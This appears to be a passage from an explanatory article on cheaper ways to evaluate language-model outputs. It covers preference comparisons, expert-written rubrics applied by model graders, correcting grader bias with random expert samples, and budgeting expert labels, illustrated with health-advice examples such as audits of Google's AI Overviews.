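Another way to save money is to ask people an easier question. In *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two models each predict a label, and a person can either supply the true label or only say which prediction is closer. Suppose the models rate the urgency of a patient's message at 3 and 8 out of 10. A doctor may need several minutes to settle on a number but only a few seconds to see that 8 is closer.

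Dong and colleagues proved that some true labels are always necessary. Suppose a doctor picks the better of two models' urgency ratings for a message. If the right answer is 10 and the closer rating is 8, the doctor still picks 8, and no number of such choices would reveal that both models rate urgent messages too low. Whether the comparisons are worth buying depends on how much the evaluator learns from them for the price. The researchers' method calculates this and uses it to divide the budget between labels and comparisons. The method did well on a collection of online requests rated for politeness, but the researchers derived the comparisons from existing human scores, so the test left out any mistakes that people would make when comparing.

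### Experts write the criteria, and others apply them

Experts judge outputs in all of these methods, but they can instead write a rubric for non-experts or a model grader to apply. A criterion such as "tells the patient not to double the next dose" takes medical knowledge to write but hardly any to check. With a rubric, the evaluator pays for the experts' work once, at the start. For *ClinConsensus*, 141 physicians built 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Applying all the criteria to 11 models takes 825,000 judgements, which model graders could make without any more of the physicians' time.

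*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reused physician-written criteria from HealthBench to audit Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. Researchers sent HealthBench's questions to Google in September 2026 and collected 3,474 Overviews, which GPT-4.1 checked against the 41,180 criteria for those questions. At 30 seconds per criterion, a physician would have needed about 343 hours, which would cost about $51,000 at $150 an hour.

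The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), perhaps partly because they averaged only 283 words and the physicians had written the criteria for chatbot conversations. About 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

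To check the grader, Agnoli and colleagues used 3,000 HealthBench examples that physicians had already graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally. The grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. So the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But none of these examples came from the overviews, and a macro-F1 score doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. A physician could have checked 400 randomly chosen verdicts on the overviews in about three and a half hours, for about $500. The researchers could then have used the combined estimate to correct the 38.2%.

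The researchers did make such a correction elsewhere in the study. A program had checked whether the pages cited in the overviews supported their statements. Human coders repeated the check on 100 statements and disagreed with the program on 19. In 16 of those, the coders found support that the program had missed, and in the other 3, the program found support that the coders did not. The program therefore understated support by (16 − 3) / 100 = 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points if the 100 statements were a random sample. After correcting for the program's errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of cited statements had support.

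HealthBench's criteria each belong to one question, so a new question needs new criteria. RubricsTree, a Google Research system (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has just over 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice and uses a model to pick the relevant ones for each question. A panel of experts built the list while reviewing 4,000 real user questions, adding criteria when the existing ones didn't cover a question. The system's verdicts agreed with those of six other experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an earlier method based on general principles. Agreement was weakest for explanations, at 0.657. Google both built the system and ran the comparison, but using a separate panel of experts makes the result more convincing.

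### What different people put on the list

Who writes the criteria also affects the result. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed specialists and lay users in nutrition and in maths teaching. They also had five language models write criteria for the same tasks. The specialists' criteria concerned facts, misconceptions and what would help the person in the long run. Lay users wrote more about presentation and whether they could use the answer. The models mostly wrote checks that the output followed the instructions.

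Specialists, lay users and models all wrote criteria before seeing any output and revised them afterwards. Specialists added criteria when they found errors, and lay users when they noticed something missing, but the models added criteria for neither reason. After seeing the output, all three groups converged on features it already contained. A list written around one model's answers may therefore reward other models for resembling that model. Specialists wrote many of their most useful criteria from the request alone, so it makes sense to ask them first and bring in lay users once there are outputs to react to. The study was small and qualitative, and it didn't test whether this order produces better evaluations.

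A list of criteria also misses problems its writers did not foresee. If an overview recommends a dangerous herbal remedy that no physician thought of, it loses no points. The 22.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often overviews contain harmful claims. *ClinConsensus* acknowledges a related weakness. Every criterion counts equally, so a missing reminder about follow-up lowers the score as much as a wrong dose. The physicians' own answers met only about 34% of the criteria, which suggests that many of the criteria describe an ideal answer rather than a safe minimum. To find these gaps, experts can read a small random sample of outputs without the list and record every serious problem. If they keep finding problems that no criterion covers, the list needs more work.

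### What can still go wrong with a corrected score

The correction is unbiased only if the expert sample is random or each output had a known chance of selection. If doctors review only the answers that users complained about, they will find more errors than average, and using their labels to correct the overall score makes the chatbot look worse than it is.

A correction for one model may also be wrong for the next. In the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, crowdworkers overrated the best machine translation by about a point more than the best human one, so applying one's correction to the other would have caused an error of about a point. Evaluators therefore need new expert labels for each new model, but the original experts may no longer be available. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions judged by people from one organisation, acknowledges that adding newer models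 becomes steadily less feasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts' time. A new panel would give different scores, but an evaluator can allow for this by having it re-judge some of the old outputs to measure how much stricter or more lenient it is.

The combined estimate can also miss rare faults, because it estimates an average. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the grader accepts all such answers, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them, in which case the correction would not account for them.

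The method estimates the judgement of whoever supplied the trusted labels. If critics label the sample, the corrected score shows what critics think, so it would be a mistake to present it as what 14-year-olds enjoy. A publisher can instead have 14-year-olds supply the trusted labels and a model supply the cheap ones, although this saves little because readers' tastes vary. An evaluator who wants to know both whether an answer is correct and whether patients understand it needs a separate trusted sample for each question.

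### How to choose a design

1. **Write down the target.** Decide whether the question is one of correctness, craft or taste, because that determines who should supply the trusted labels.
2. **Ask who or what can check it.** If a program can settle the question, use the program. If a small trial shows that careful outsiders catch most errors, use a screened crowd. If they need only a list of what to look for, have experts write the list. Otherwise, experts have to judge at least a sample of the outputs themselves.
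3. **Consider the worst single output.** An average is enough for choosing between two chatbots that write product descriptions. If one bad answer could injure somebody, experts should also search the riskiest kinds of request, and for some uses a person should approve each output before anyone acts on it.
4. **Run a pilot.** Collect trusted and cheap labels on about 100 random outputs and calculate the correlation. If it is below about 0.5, spend the money on trusted labels alone, unless the cheap ones cost almost nothing.
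5. **Divide the budget.** Set the margin of error that the decision needs, calculate how many labels of each kind will achieve it, and keep enough money to repeat the work when the model changes.

Suppose the hospital wants to know the share of correct answers to within three percentage points. A doctor takes three minutes per answer at $150 an hour, so each label costs $7.50. Doctors alone would need to judge about 1,070 answers, for $8,000. In the pilot, a model grader that costs less than a cent per answer gives grades that have a correlation of 0.6 with the doctors' labels. If it grades all 10,000 answers, the doctors need to judge only about 710, and the total cost falls to $5,400. A pilot of 100 answers gives only a rough estimate of the correlation, so the doctors could need to judge anywhere from about 530 to 850 answers. The hospital should recalculate this number as the labels come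 in.

With the $2,600 it expects to save, the hospital could pay a pharmacist at the same rate to check 300 more answers about high-risk doses. If the pharmacist finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the chatbot gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. The hospital still has to ask patients whether they understand the answers.
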